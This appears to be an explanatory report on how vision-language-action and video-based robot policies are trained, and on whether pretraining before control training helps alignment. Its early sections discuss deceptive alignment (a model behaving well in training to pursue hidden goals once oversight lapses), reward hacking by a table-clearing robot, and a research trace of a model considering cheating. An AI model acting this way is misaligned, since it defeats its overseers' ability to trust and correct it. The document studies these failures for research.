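# Pretrained video, robotics and multimodal world models as foundations for embodied agents

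## What is the knowledge-first order, and why might it matter for alignment?

An embodied agent is an AI system that acts through a body, such as a robot arm, a humanoid, a car, or sometimes a figure in a simulated world. For most of the history of robotics, engineers programmed these systems by hand or trained each one for a single narrow job. Many groups now start with a large neural network that has already learned from text, images or video, then train it to control a body. Researchers call the broad first phase pretraining.

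Language models are trained in a similar way. A model first learns to predict text, and only later do its developers train it towards an objective. This knowledge-first order has drawn the attention of people who work on alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers and users intend. Several writers think it makes alignment easier, because the model already represents a good deal of what people want before anyone starts shaping its aims. It is much less clear whether a robot that starts from a pretrained network inherits that advantage, since it has to turn predictions into physical actions, which can be done in several ways.

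### Prediction first, objectives second

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining it processes an enormous quantity of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The developers minimise the loss

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token that really came next and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. An algorithm called gradient descent works out which small change to each weight would lower the loss, makes the change, and repeats. Nobody has to label anything, which is why people call this unsupervised (or self-supervised) learning. To predict the next line of a quarrel between neighbours it helps to encode something about fences and also something about resentment, and so the weights come to hold a lot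 of information about the world and the people in it.

Pretraining produces a model that continues text, which is not yet an assistant. Developers next fine-tune it by training it further, with far less data, on examples of the behaviour they want, such as requests paired with good answers. Then comes reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model produces answers, something scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a second model trained on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic checker.

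### A robot clears a table

The vocabulary of robot learning is easiest to explain with an example. After breakfast, someone tells a household robot to clear the kitchen table. The table holds two dirty plates, an empty glass, and a half-full mug of tea whose owner has gone to answer the door.

A world model predicts how a situation will develop, often given an action. This can be written as $p(o_{t+1} \mid o_t, a_t)$, where $o_t$ is what the robot observes and $a_t$ is what it does. For example, a world model might predict that tea will spill if the robot tilts the mug, or that a glass will fall if the robot pushes it a hand's width to the left. The policy, $\pi(a_t \mid o_t, g)$, chooses the robot's actions by turning the camera image and the instruction $g$ into motor commands. A policy can use a world model but doesn't have to.

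There are two main ways to train a policy. In imitation learning, a person clears a table a few hundred times by operating the robot remotely, and developers train the policy to reproduce the recorded movements. This resembles next-token prediction, with motor commands in place of words. In reinforcement learning, the robot tries different actions, and training reinforces those that increase a reward, a number that scores the result. Suppose the reward is 1 if an overhead camera detects a bare tabletop and 0 otherwise. The robot gets a reward of 1 for carrying the plates to the sink, but also for sweeping everything onto the floor or pouring away the tea.

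Most people would leave the tea alone. A pretrained model may well represent this too, in the sense that it would answer correctly if shown a photograph of the scene and asked about the mug. But that representation may not affect what the arm does.

### Drives without concepts

The pessimistic argument that the optimists want to answer starts from natural selection. Selection favoured ancestral humans by one criterion, inclusive genetic fitness, which is roughly how many copies of its genes an organism leaves behind, counting those its relatives carry. Yet humans mostly do not care about that. They have hunger, lust, a taste for sugar and fat, and affection for their children. Acting on these drives tended to spread genes in the environment where they arose, but often does not in a world with contraception and ice cream. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI),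 a non-profit that has long warned about advanced AI, takes this as evidence that optimising very hard for one target can still produce minds that aim at something else.

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher far less worried than Yudkowsky, replied in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* (2023). He argued that selection could not have installed a desire for genetic fitness as such, because people had no concept for that desire to attach to until biologists formulated inclusive fitness in the 1960s. Selection could adjust only the genome, and through it the reward circuitry through which each person learns, over a lifetime, to like some things and avoid others. Pope compares this to trying to land a plane at a particular airport when one can only choose the shape of the fuselage at take-off.

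Every learning process has three levels. Instructions configure the learning (the genome in a person, the training code in an AI), a store holds what has been learned (synaptic connections or weights), and momentary activity applies the store to the current situation. Natural selection acts almost entirely on the instructions, because children do not inherit what their parents learned, whereas gradient descent changes the store directly. If a model has values, they are in the same weights as its knowledge, so training can change them.

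On this accounting, the ancestral and modern humans in the ice cream story are separate training runs of a similar learner on different data, rather than one trained system that goes wrong in a new environment. The modern run includes ice cream, with a burst of reward each time somebody eats it. Pope draws the simple lesson that developers shouldn't reward their AI for bad actions. He admits that this isn't easy, since much reinforcement learning uses learned reward functions whose exact shape their makers don't know. The bare-table reward, which is given for the tea too, is a crude example.

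Pope used related reasoning in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which disputes the forecast that an AI's capabilities will suddenly outpace its training as human culture outpaced genetic change. The AI newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution provides no evidence* that fully explaining one development in human history is no reason to stop citing evolution altogether, since that standard would rule out most historical comparisons. His objection seems fair, as selection did produce general intelligence and minds with aims of their own. But selection worked on creatures that could not represent its target, so it is weak evidence about a process in which the learner already has the target concept, and the optimists' argument needs little more than that.

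Humans, however, the one example of minds with human values, are an imperfect example of the knowledge-first order. Pope finds that learning within a human lifetime closely resembles AI training, since the brain also learns mostly by prediction, with a smaller amount of reinforcement learning to direct it. But the brain does both at once. An infant is hungry on its first day, long before it can predict much. A robot that learns to predict and act at the same time might therefore be more like a human than like a language model.

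### How a concept might become a goal

Removing a bad analogy does not show that things will go well. John Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020), written before ChatGPT, makes a positive argument and gives cautious odds. It starts with a perfect molecule-by-molecule simulation of some people, which would contain everything there is to know about their values because it would predict whatever they did. That predictive power alone would not let us point to their values, because nothing in the simulation marks which pattern of molecules is the relevant one.

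Neural networks do seem to develop identifiable internal representations of familiar concepts. For example, researchers can find a single neuron in an image network, or a direction in the space of its activations, that responds to trees. Wentworth explains this by calling "tree" a natural abstraction, meaning a summary that keeps only the information about a thing that matters at a distance. The exact position of each cell in the trunk has no detectable effect on anything a hundred metres away, because noise swamps it. A network with limited capacity cannot store every detail, so it benefits from storing the summary. Human values are a property of an object, more like a tree's branching pattern than the tree itself, but Wentworth still gives about a 70% chance that a broad class of systems trained only to predict will develop a simple internal representation of them.

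Wentworth doubts the second stage most. Any data about what people want is a proxy. Ratings, for instance, record which button a rater pressed, and a capable enough learner might just model the button presses. To avoid this, the data must be good enough that the system's existing representation of human values fits it well, but noisy enough that the system never learns the details of the rating process. The system would then use its model of human values as a stand-in for the developers' proxy. Wentworth says that there may be no data quality that meets both conditions, expects most objectives used in practice to fall outside any such range, and gives this stage a 10–20% chance of working. Multiplied by 70%, that gives 7–14%, in line with the roughly 10% he gives the whole path (perhaps half that in the long run). The failure he most expects is deception in a loose sense, where developers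 try things and keep what looks right, and so select for systems that look right.

According to an aside in the essay, the second-stage objective need not be "satisfy human values", a point that may matter more for robots than for chatbots. If developers train for an ordinary task, the system could use its model of what people value to fill in whatever the task description leaves out. For example, "clear the table" doesn't specify what to do with a mug that still has tea in it. Nobody is going to write a reward function that covers every such case, so a policy that could fill these gaps from its pretraining would be very useful.

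Order matters even more to the argument in David Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*. In deceptive alignment, a model acquires a goal other than the intended one, represents the fact that it is in training, and behaves well so that it can pursue its own goal once oversight lapses. Wheaton lists four requirements for this. The model must have goals about the outside world, and those goals must extend beyond the current training episode. It must understand the "base goal", meaning what its trainers want. It must also have situational awareness, meaning that it understands it is a model in training and that its behavior now affects how training changes it.

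Wheaton argues that pretraining gives a model an understanding of the base goal without giving it long-term goals. The model's guess at one token does not affect which token comes next in the training text, so it cannot gain a later advantage by predicting badly now. When fine-tuning starts to favour purposeful behaviour, the model already has a concept like "follow directions within ethical limits", and aiming at it is the most direct way to get a high score.

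The knowledge-first order works even if the model's concept of what its trainers want is flawed. If a model's goal is simply its own mistaken idea of what they want, it cannot be deceiving them, because it has no second idea to conceal. Where the mistake lowers reward, training corrects the idea and the goal changes with it. The danger arises when a model forms a goal first, such as making paperclips, and only afterwards learns what its trainers want. It then has two separate representations, and it can earn reward by acting as the trainers want while keeping its own goal.

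The argument depends on training cases where an aligned model and a misaligned one would act differently. If no breakfast in the robot's training data includes an unfinished drink, then "remove everything" and "remove what people have finished with" earn identical scores, and the scores don't push gradient descent toward either one. Wheaton finds it hard to imagine such a perfect proxy lasting through a diverse training set. That is reasonable for a language model, but such a proxy is rather easy to imagine for a robot that has seen a few hundred tables. The resulting failure, such as throwing away somebody's unfinished tea, would involve no deception. Wheaton's figure of under 1% doesn't cover this kind of failure, or models that chase reward by any available means.

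Wheaton says his argument applies only where large amounts of pretraining data exist, and that "AI operating robotics may not work this way". He adds that aligned models for text and video could help with research on robots, and that a general system with a language component would at least accept instructions in words. His example is a scaled-up Gato, a DeepMind network that handled text, video games and a robot arm. Robot builders have since worked hard to supply the missing pretraining with text, images and video, but this does not establish that the safety argument applies to their systems.

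Joe Carlsmith presents a weaker and probably more defensible version in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025). Carlsmith is a philosopher who joined Anthropic shortly after writing it, and he speaks for himself. He argues that language models have to represent helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty very early in their development, which makes these concepts more likely to structure the motives that later training produces. In a December 2025 talk, he described human-like representations as at least "available to structure AI preferences and personas", whereas our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness that could structure their motives.

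As evidence, Carlsmith cites interpretability research, which often finds features inside models that people can recognise, though he notes a serious selection effect. He adds that fairly basic RLHF has produced decent behaviour that carries over to new situations, and complains that pessimists count episodes of bad behaviour but ignore its absence elsewhere. Still, he is not very reassured, and thinks it quite plausible that the motives of current systems would look strange if anyone understood them properly. The talk includes a trace from research on scheming in which a model deciding whether to cheat on a task lapses into near-gibberish and mentions "meta-level watchers". The trace also weakens any hope that models will go on lacking situational awareness for long.

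Wentworth hopes for an AI that pursues a basically correct model of human values. Carlsmith would settle for one that follows instructions and refuses certain kinds of action, such as resisting shutdown, and he thinks rough concepts could be enough for that. Similarly, an image classifier may sort ordinary photographs well even if a doctored picture can fool it. By Carlsmith's standard, the kitchen robot has to follow its owner's instructions and stop when told to, but it doesn't have to share anyone's values.

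### Knowing is not caring

The main objection to all of this, which Carlsmith raises himself, is that a system can represent what people want and not act on it, or in the slogan, "the genie knows but doesn't care." MIRI's 2017 technical agenda gives an example, which Matthew Barnett reproduces in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). People who learn that natural selection "intended" sexual pleasure for the sake of reproduction do not conclude that contraception is abhorrent. They understand the process that made them, but this doesn't change their preferences.

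Humans are a good example, but a drives-first one. They acquired the concept of fitness long after their drives were in place, which is exactly the sequence Wheaton calls dangerous. Their case shows that understanding does not turn into motivation by itself, but it is weak evidence about what happens when the understanding comes first and an optimiser then searches for something to use as a goal.

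Barnett concedes that GPT-4 may not care about human values, but says there were always two problems: specifying a function that separates good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person does, and getting an AI to pursue what that function favours. He reads MIRI's writers as having once presented both as hard, and argues that GPT-4 has gone a long way towards solving the first, because anyone can ask it whether an outcome is good and get a sensible answer. (As MIRI's Nate Soares remembers it, the hard part was always making the AI care.) Barnett expected that people would soon be able to ask such questions of models that also handle images. In the kitchen, a developer could show the table before and after to a vision-language model, which takes in pictures and text and produces text, and use its verdict on the missing tea as a reward. That would be useful, but the knowledge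 would be in the vision-language model, and the policy that moves the arm might have none of it.

The reply to "knows but doesn't care" is that training finds some solutions more easily than others. Gradient descent changes the weights in small steps. If the network already has a compact representation of what the user wants, a modest adjustment can connect it to behaviour, whereas a new proxy has to be learned from scratch. Wheaton relies heavily on this argument, Carlsmith less so.

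But pretraining also makes other concepts available. A model of human writing also represents flattery, passing an inspection, and what a tired rater will approve. These fit the reward about as well as the intended concept does, and better wherever raters make mistakes, so making the intended concept available doesn't ensure that training selects it. Wentworth's narrow window is an attempt to address this problem, but he thinks it is unlikely to work.

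How easy a concept is to find also affects where training starts more than where it ends. If training runs long enough, a concept that the model learned quickly can give way to one that it learned more slowly but that scores slightly better. Steven Byrnes, in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), describes something similar for a hypothetical brain-like AI, whose learning algorithm keeps fitting its motives to the reward function until they lead it to exploit the function's errors. When Pope wrote in 2023, reinforcement learning was a fairly small addition at the end of a language model's training. Developers now use much more of it, so whatever pretraining contributes has to survive more reinforcement learning.

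All of this is argument, not experiment. None of these essays trains the same network in both orders and compares the results. What they do supply is a reasonably precise idea of which features of language-model training carry the weight, and for any embodied system one can ask about those features separately:

1. Does the system learn to predict the world before anyone trains it to act or to pursue an objective?
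2. Does that early knowledge survive control training (any training that teaches a model to output actions), and does it guide what the robot does?
3. Does prediction already yield human-like conduct, as it does in a language model, where pretraining turns observations of people fairly directly into behaviour, a feature that Byrnes has stressed?
4. Is what people want among the things the system learns, so that it represents the tea's owner coming back as well as the mug's handle?
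5. Where does the objective come from, whether demonstrations, a learned reward or costs that a designer builds in as Yann LeCun proposes, and how hard does training push on it?

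## In what order are vision-language-action models trained?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a robot policy made by training a vision-language model to output actions. The name dates from *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown et al., 2023), which trained two of Google's vision-language models to control a robot arm. Most companies that want one network to do many jobs on many robots have since copied the idea. A vision-language model is usually built from a language model, so a VLA has already learned from large amounts of text and many images before it first controls a robot.

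π0 ("pi-zero"), which the robotics company Physical Intelligence released in 2024, is the easiest VLA to follow through training. It is old for this field, but *π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes the training in detail, and later models mostly use variations of the same recipe.

### From text to folded laundry

π0 starts as text. Its backbone, the large pretrained network to which the company added action outputs, is PaliGemma, an open vision-language model from Google with 3 billion parameters. Most of those parameters belong to a language model, which learned by next-token prediction in the way the previous section described. At this point the network can continue a recipe or explain how to load a dishwasher, but it has no way to take in a picture.

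Image-text training teaches the language model to use images. An image encoder converts each image into a series of vectors in the same space as the word vectors, so the language model can process them like text. The training data are images paired with captions or with questions and answers. The loss is still the next-token loss, but each prediction now depends on the image as well as the preceding words.

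The main dataset behind RT-2's vision-language models began as about 10 billion image-text pairs in 109 languages, from which Google kept the 10% whose images and text matched best. After training on such data, a model can look at a photograph of a breakfast table and report that the mug is half full, but nobody has trained it to predict what the tea will do if something bumps the mug. Black and colleagues remark that models of this kind learn about physical interaction only through abstract descriptions.

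The next stage is training on robot data. Physical Intelligence trained π0 on about 10,000 hours of demonstrations, covering 68 tasks and seven arrangements of robot arms and bases, and added public data from 22 kinds of robot. Each training example contains camera images, the robot's joint angles, a written instruction, and the commands that followed. The company calls this stage "pre-training", which is confusing because the model is already learning to control robots. After this stage, the model could fold a T-shirt that lay flat and clear an easy table, with almost perfect scores over ten attempts at each. Clearing the table meant putting dishes in one bin and rubbish in another. The score was the fraction of objects that ended up in the right bin, so it didn't measure whether the robot could leave an object on the table when it belonged there.

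Task-specific tuning comes last. The company continued training the model on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of demonstrations of one job, ranging from 5 hours for the simplest job to 100 or more for the hardest. The tuned models could take crumpled clothes out of a bin and fold them, or put together a cardboard box. Black and colleagues wanted both kinds of robot data because good demonstrations contain few mistakes, so a model trained only on them doesn't learn to recover from mistakes, while a model trained only on the messier data is clumsy.

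The π0 paper compares these two stages of robot training to the pretraining and post-training of a language model. The comparison works for the data but less well for the objective. Language model developers typically switch from training the model to predict text to training it to earn a reward, whereas π0 is trained to imitate recorded actions in both stages.

### What imitation asks for

The imitation objective fits on one line. If $o_t$ is what the robot observes, $\ell$ is the instruction and $a_{t:t+H}$ is the next short run of commands in the recording, training looks for

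$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_{t:t+H} \mid o_t, \ell)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of demonstrations. In words: pick a moment from a recording, check how probable the policy thinks the demonstrator's next movements were, and adjust the weights to make them more probable. Do this for every moment in the dataset, over and over. A policy that does well on this measure moves as the person operating the robot would have moved in the same scene with the same instruction.

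Mehta, Hazarika and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Unified Robot Learning*, set this beside the objective of reinforcement learning, which is to maximise

$$J(\pi_\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t R(x_t, a_t, c)\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward for taking action $a_t$ in state $x_t$ when the task is $c$, and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less. The average is over what happens when the policy itself acts. The imitation objective contains no $R$, so it doesn't measure whether the table ends up clear. If the operators in the recordings all left unfinished drinks alone, or all carried them to the sink, the policy would learn to do the same without anyone having written the rule down.

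Brohan and colleagues trained RT-2 with the ordinary language-model loss, so its imitation learning is next-token prediction. Going from knowledge to control is therefore a smaller change for a VLA than the word "control" suggests. The model goes from predicting what people write to predicting what a robot operator does, and it need not acquire any goal of its own.

### Actions as tokens, or from a separate network

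A language model outputs tokens and a robot arm needs numbers, and there are two main ways to get from one to the other.

RT-2 represents robot actions as tokens from the language model's own vocabulary. Each action has three numbers for the change of position, three for the change of rotation, one for the gripper, and a flag that ends the episode. Brohan and colleagues divided the range of each continuous quantity into 256 equal bins, so that an action becomes a string of eight integers such as "1 128 124 136 121 158 111 255". One of their two vision-language models already had a token for every integer up to 1,000, and in the other they reassigned the 256 least used tokens to represent the bins. The robot data then have the same form as questions about pictures, where the question is what action the robot should take and the answer is a string of integers. While the robot is running, the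 software allows the network to choose only valid action tokens.

Training a vision-language model to output actions as tokens requires no new parameters, and the weights that hold its pretrained knowledge also produce the robot's movements. But this method is slow. The largest RT-2 model, with 55 billion parameters, produced one to three actions a second, and the 5-billion-parameter version produced about five.

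π0 has a separate action network, which Black and colleagues call an action expert. It has 300 million parameters and reads the backbone's internal activations. It outputs 50 commands at a time, known as an action chunk, and on a robot that takes 50 commands a second a chunk lasts one second.

The commands are continuous, so π0 can't pick them from a list of tokens. It uses a method called flow matching. Take a real chunk of actions $A$ from a demonstration and a chunk of random noise $\epsilon$, and mix them in some proportion $\tau$ between 0 and 1:

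$$A^\tau = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\epsilon$$

The action network sees the mixture and the observation, and has to work out the direction that leads from the noise to the real actions. Its loss is the squared error

$$\left\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau, o) - (A - \epsilon) \right\rVert^2$$

(Black and colleagues print the target with the opposite sign, as $\epsilon - A$, presumably by mistake, since this would send their own sampling procedure away from the data.) To act, the robot starts with pure noise and takes ten small steps in the directions the network gives, which turns the noise into a smooth movement.

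Flow matching's indirect procedure is useful when operators do the same task in different ways. Suppose half of them reached past the glass on its left and half on its right. A network trained to output a single best guess might steer between the two routes and knock the glass over. Flow matching can represent both routes and pick one. It maximises an approximate lower bound on the log-probability in the imitation objective, not the log-probability itself.

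In *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of 89 works, Kadam and Parsa (2026) call flow-matching action networks the current default in frontier systems. They also list several compromises, such as compressing a chunk of actions into fewer tokens, which makes token-based models up to five times faster to train.

Whether a model produces actions as tokens or through a separate network affects the training order. Black and colleagues initialised π0's action network from scratch, so the part that issues motor commands, about 9% of the model's parameters, has only had control training. Only the backbone learned about the world first. This may not matter much, since the action network gets all its information about the scene from the backbone. Still, the knowledge-first order describes RT-2 more accurately than π0.

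### "Move coke can to Taylor Swift"

RT-2 is the best example of what the early training stages contribute, because Brohan and colleagues tested it on instructions that its robot data could not have taught it. That data came from 13 robots, which spent 17 months in an office kitchen practising seven skills, such as opening a drawer or moving one object near another. In one test, described in Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, the researchers put a can of Coke on a counter with framed photographs of Snoop Dogg, Tom Cruise and Taylor Swift, and told the robot to "move coke can to Taylor Swift". It picked up the can and moved it towards her picture.

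The network learned the movement from the robot data, where "move X near Y" was one of the seven skills. It learned who Taylor Swift is and what she looks like from the web, since she appears nowhere in the demonstrations, and it had to connect the two. Karol Hausman, who worked on RT-2 and co-wrote the π0 paper, told Understanding AI that this was when it "clicked for us that it could actually work".

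The larger RT-2 model succeeded in 53% of the celebrity trials and the other RT-2 model in 33%, compared with 20% for RT-1, a much smaller predecessor with no vision-language model inside it. The researchers ran each instruction five times, so if there were just these three celebrities, 53% would be eight successes in fifteen. A robot that reliably delivered the can to a randomly chosen photograph would score about 33%, so the celebrity trials alone are weak evidence that RT-2 uses knowledge from the web.

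The larger model did much better than RT-1, however, on instructions that involve symbols, such as moving a can near the numeral 3 or on top of a picture of a heart. It scored 82% on these, and RT-1 scored 16%. Across the wider set of tests that includes these, it scored 60% and RT-1 scored 17%.

On the tasks in the robot data, however, the two RT-2 models scored 91% and 93%, and RT-1 scored 92%. Training on text and images made no visible difference to tasks the robot had already practised, and it didn't teach the robot any new movements. RT-2 performed poorly at wiping with a towel, using tools, and grasping objects by their handles. In one recorded failure, a pen it was pushing rolled off the table.

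Brohan and colleagues also trained the 5-billion-parameter version from random weights, without vision-language pretraining. It succeeded 9% of the time on new objects, backgrounds and surroundings. The same network succeeded 42% of the time when it started from the pretrained weights and then trained on robot data alone, and 44% when the researchers kept mixing in the original web data, which they call co-fine-tuning. This is good evidence that a large network needs vision-language pretraining to cope with anything unfamiliar. Physical Intelligence ran a similar comparison for π0, which followed spoken-style commands far better than a version without that pretraining. But that version was also about a seventh of the size, and Black and colleagues concede that they couldn't separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of size.

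Both comparisons show that robots do better at tasks when they learn about the world before learning to act than when they skip that first step. Neither tests the reverse order or measures a robot's aims, so they don't show whether a robot that learned to act first and studied the world later would end up with different aims.

### How the 2026 models differ

Physical Intelligence's next model, π0.5, made two changes that are relevant here. It writes out a short subtask in words before it produces the movement, and it trains on web data and robot data together. Kadam and Parsa report from its experiments that data from other robots and other places were important for working in unfamiliar homes. The web data helped mainly with objects missing from the robot data, and their effect on overall success was not statistically significant. (The experiment concerned web data mixed in during robot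 training. π0.5 still had a pretrained backbone.)

The company's π0.7, presented in April 2026 (Ai, Amin and colleagues, *π0.7*, 2026), begins with a 4-billion-parameter vision-language model from Google's Gemma 3 family and adds an action network of 860 million parameters. The early training stages are much as before. The model then trains on a far more varied mix of demonstrations, failed attempts, recordings of earlier models working on their own, first-person video of people, questions about images, and plain text. It therefore keeps learning about the world while it learns to act, although it starts learning about the world long before.

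Imitating failures would be a bad idea if the model couldn't tell them apart from successes, so Ai and colleagues add labels to the prompt. Annotators score each episode for quality from 1 to 5 and mark the stretches that contain mistakes, and the prompt also gives the episode's length. When the robot is in use, its operators always ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. The imitation objective is the same as before except that the instruction $\ell$ becomes a longer context. But the training data now includes people's judgements of what counts as good work, and operators use the prompt to request behaviour that was judged good.

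Some of the recordings came from an earlier model that the company had trained with reinforcement learning (the subject of a later section). By copying them, π0.7 learns behaviour that was shaped by a reward, without receiving a reward itself. Without any task-specific tuning, it matched the specialised models at making espresso, folding laundry and building boxes, and was faster at the last two. This suggests that the final stage of the π0 recipe had become optional, at least for tasks in the training data.

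It has not gone away, however. In October 2026 Physical Intelligence opened a service, described in its *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), that lets customers upload demonstrations from their own robots and tune one of its latest models on them. Customers then test the result and use its failures to decide what to record next. One customer, Almond, spent four days on this and got a robot to smooth the edges of spacers that go into its own assembly. Customers may now do the last round of training themselves, and so have the final say over what the robot imitates.

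Google DeepMind's newest VLA is Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Parada introduced in November 2026 as the company's most capable so far (*Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026). Gemini Robotics 2, released less than four months earlier in July, extended control from arms and hands to a humanoid's whole body (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, 2026). Google also has a separate vision-language model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, which The Decoder describes as a higher-level control system (*Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*). General reasoning and motor control are therefore partly in different networks.

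How Google trains these systems is harder to establish. Kadam and Parsa complain that the first Gemini Robotics paper does not explain how its vision-language backbone and action decoder were connected or trained, and that the paper on version 1.5 credits a "Motion Transfer" mechanism without describing its design. According to ETV Bharat's *Gemini Robotics 2* (2026), Google claims that the model can adapt to an entirely new robot body in a few hours, which suggests a short final stage of tuning for each body. A model that Google calls a VLA almost certainly starts from a pretrained vision-language model, since that is what the term means, but the rest of the training order is guesswork.

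NVIDIA's GR00T models, built mainly for humanoids, pair a slow vision-language model with a fast action network, and the two are trained together. Kadam and Parsa count 780,000 simulated robot trajectories in the training data of the first version, GR00T N1, along with artificial trajectories made by a video generator. For N1.7, the latest version they cover, they report 20,000 hours of first-person video, about twice the number of robot hours used to train π0. NVIDIA still starts from a vision-language model, but it puts much more material between the web data and the real robot data than π0's training does: simulated arms, generated video, and human hands doing ordinary jobs.

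### An inherited order

All the VLAs whose training is public roughly follow the knowledge-first order. Their backbones learn from text and images before they are trained to act, although their action networks may skip this stage and training on web data may continue during control training. This is mildly encouraging for the alignment argument, because a concept such as "a drink somebody hasn't finished" is probably in the network before the first demonstration, and control training could in principle use it.

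A VLA learns about the world first because it starts as a language model and is later trained to control a robot. Robot builders chose this order for practical reasons rather than from studying robots. Brohan and colleagues noted that the best language and vision models had learned from billions of tokens and images, that robot data were unlikely to reach that scale soon, and that others had already paid to train those models. Black and colleagues likewise chose PaliGemma because it was convenient and small, though they noted that their design could in principle start from scratch.

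That makes VLAs weak evidence that the order holds outside language, since counting them separately from language models largely counts the same example twice. Without the text, VLAs would provide very little evidence that a robot needs to understand the world before it can act in it. RT-1 succeeded 92% of the time on familiar tasks without a vision-language model, which suggests that a robot doesn't need this understanding for a fixed set of tasks.

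In the early stages of training, a VLA learns what things are called, what people say about them and what they look like in photographs. It learns how things move, such as how a mug shifts when a gripper closes on it, almost entirely from robot data, while it is also learning to act. π0.7 gets some help with this from a separate image generator, pretrained on web data, which produces an image of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. The policy then works out the movement needed to get there. A robot policy whose whole backbone was pretrained to predict video would be a better test of this training order, because it would learn about motion before it learned to act.

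## In what order are robot policies built on video models trained?

Video models learn how things move, which VLAs have to learn mostly from robot data. Robot builders can take a network that generates video, train it further on robot recordings, and have it output motor commands along with the frames. The result is a world action model (WAM), a robot policy made from a video or world model and trained to predict future observations and actions. The name is recent, but researchers were trying the idea by 2023.

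### Learning to continue a video

Most WAMs start from a video diffusion model, which learns from web clips and their captions. A compressor first shrinks each clip. In Wan 2.1, an open video model from Alibaba that several robotics groups use, each compressed frame represents about four real frames, and each point in it represents a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. The network then learns by flow matching, as π0 does, but it recovers a compressed clip from noise, whereas π0 recovers a chunk of actions. It uses the clip's opening frame and caption as input. Given a new opening frame and a description, the trained model can turn pure noise into a new clip.

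The video model learns without reward by predicting the frames that actually come next, as a language model learns by predicting the next token. Continuing a clip of someone filling a mug with tea is hard without representing, in some form, where the tea goes. But this training teaches the model only to predict future frames, not to output the commands a robot arm needs.

*Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act*, a long review of the field from NVIDIA, includes a small test of what a video model can do before any robot training. Google's Veo 3.1 received one image of a robot arm beside a toaster and a request for a clip in which the arm pushes the lever and then picks up an orange. The movements were smooth and came in the right order, but the lever never went all the way down, and at times the arm seemed to pull it up. The two-fingered gripper also turned into a four-fingered hand. This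 was a single attempt, but the errors make sense. The web has plenty of footage of hands and toasters but very little of this robot, so robot data have to supply the rest.

### UniPi's plan in pictures

UniPi, which Yilun Du and colleagues presented in 2023, divides the work between two networks. A video generator takes the current camera image and an instruction, and produces a short clip of the robot following the instruction. A separate network takes consecutive frames and outputs the command that would move the arm from one to the next. Inferring an action from the observations before and after it is called inverse dynamics. In the breakfast table example, the generator would show a gripper closing on a plate and carrying it to the sink, and the second network would compute the joint movements from those frames without needing any information about the task.

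Du and colleagues had to pretrain their video generator from scratch. NVIDIA estimates that this took very roughly 167 ZFLOPs, or $1.67 \times 10^{23}$ arithmetic operations, far more than most robotics laboratories can run. A couple of years later, good open video models such as Wan made this pretraining unnecessary.

Several groups still generate a video first and then derive the robot's actions from it. 1X does this for its NEO humanoid, using text-conditioned video generation. Harvard's Kempner Institute has built a similar planner, and its paper, *Large Video Planner*, reports that the planner consistently beat leading VLAs on unfamiliar tasks in the builders' own tests.

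Other researchers trained one network to predict frames and actions together. An early example, GR-1, first learned to predict internet video and then trained on robot data to predict both. On CALVIN, a simulated test with five instructions in a row, it completed an average of 3.06 instructions in a room absent from its training data. The earlier methods in the comparison averaged less than one. GR-1's policy network had only about 21 million parameters, so the result made the approach look promising but not yet practical.

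### DreamZero's two predictions in one network

DreamZero applies joint prediction to a modern video model. Ye, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies*, presented it in February 2026. They work at NVIDIA, and their starting point was the 14-billion-parameter version of Wan 2.1. Leaving out the robot's joint positions, which the network also receives, they describe its task like this:

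$$p(\text{future video}, \text{actions} \mid \text{past}, \text{instruction}) = p(\text{future video} \mid \text{past}, \text{instruction}) \times p(\text{actions} \mid \text{past and future video})$$

The probability that a particular clip and actions come next is the probability of the clip, given what the robot has seen and been told, multiplied by the probability of the actions, given the clip and what the robot has seen.

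The model has already learned from web video to predict clips from a description. From robot data, it still has to learn what this robot looks like in motion, but mainly it has to learn inverse dynamics, which means inferring a movement from the frames before and after it. This is easier than going from an instruction to a movement, because those frames nearly determine the movement. Closing the gripper also takes much the same command whether the task involves plates or socks. Each pair of neighbouring frames in a recording is therefore a usable example, whatever the operator was doing, so Ye and colleagues could collect varied recordings instead of hundreds of repetitions of the same job.

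Ye and colleagues drop the instruction from the equation's last term, where probability theory alone would keep it. This assumes that the clip shows everything the instruction implied about the movement. The assumption is mostly reasonable, though a picture won't show how hard to squeeze a paper cup. But DreamZero is one network that always receives the instruction, and nothing in the training forces it to infer its actions from the clip.

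In *OpenWAM*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) at Stanford trained separate inverse dynamics models on ten simulated tasks, froze them, and connected each to video predictors they had adapted to four other tasks. A model that received the instruction and the earlier history along with the predicted clip succeeded 47% of the time. One trained on the same data that received only the current situation and the clip succeeded 94% of the time. The researchers suspect that the model with more information had learned a shortcut from instructions to movements. The restricted model also needed varied data, including unsuccessful movements, and succeeded only 44.5% of the time when trained on demonstrations alone. These results suggest that a network can be made to learn only inverse dynamics from robot data, but its builders have to restrict its inputs and vary its training data.

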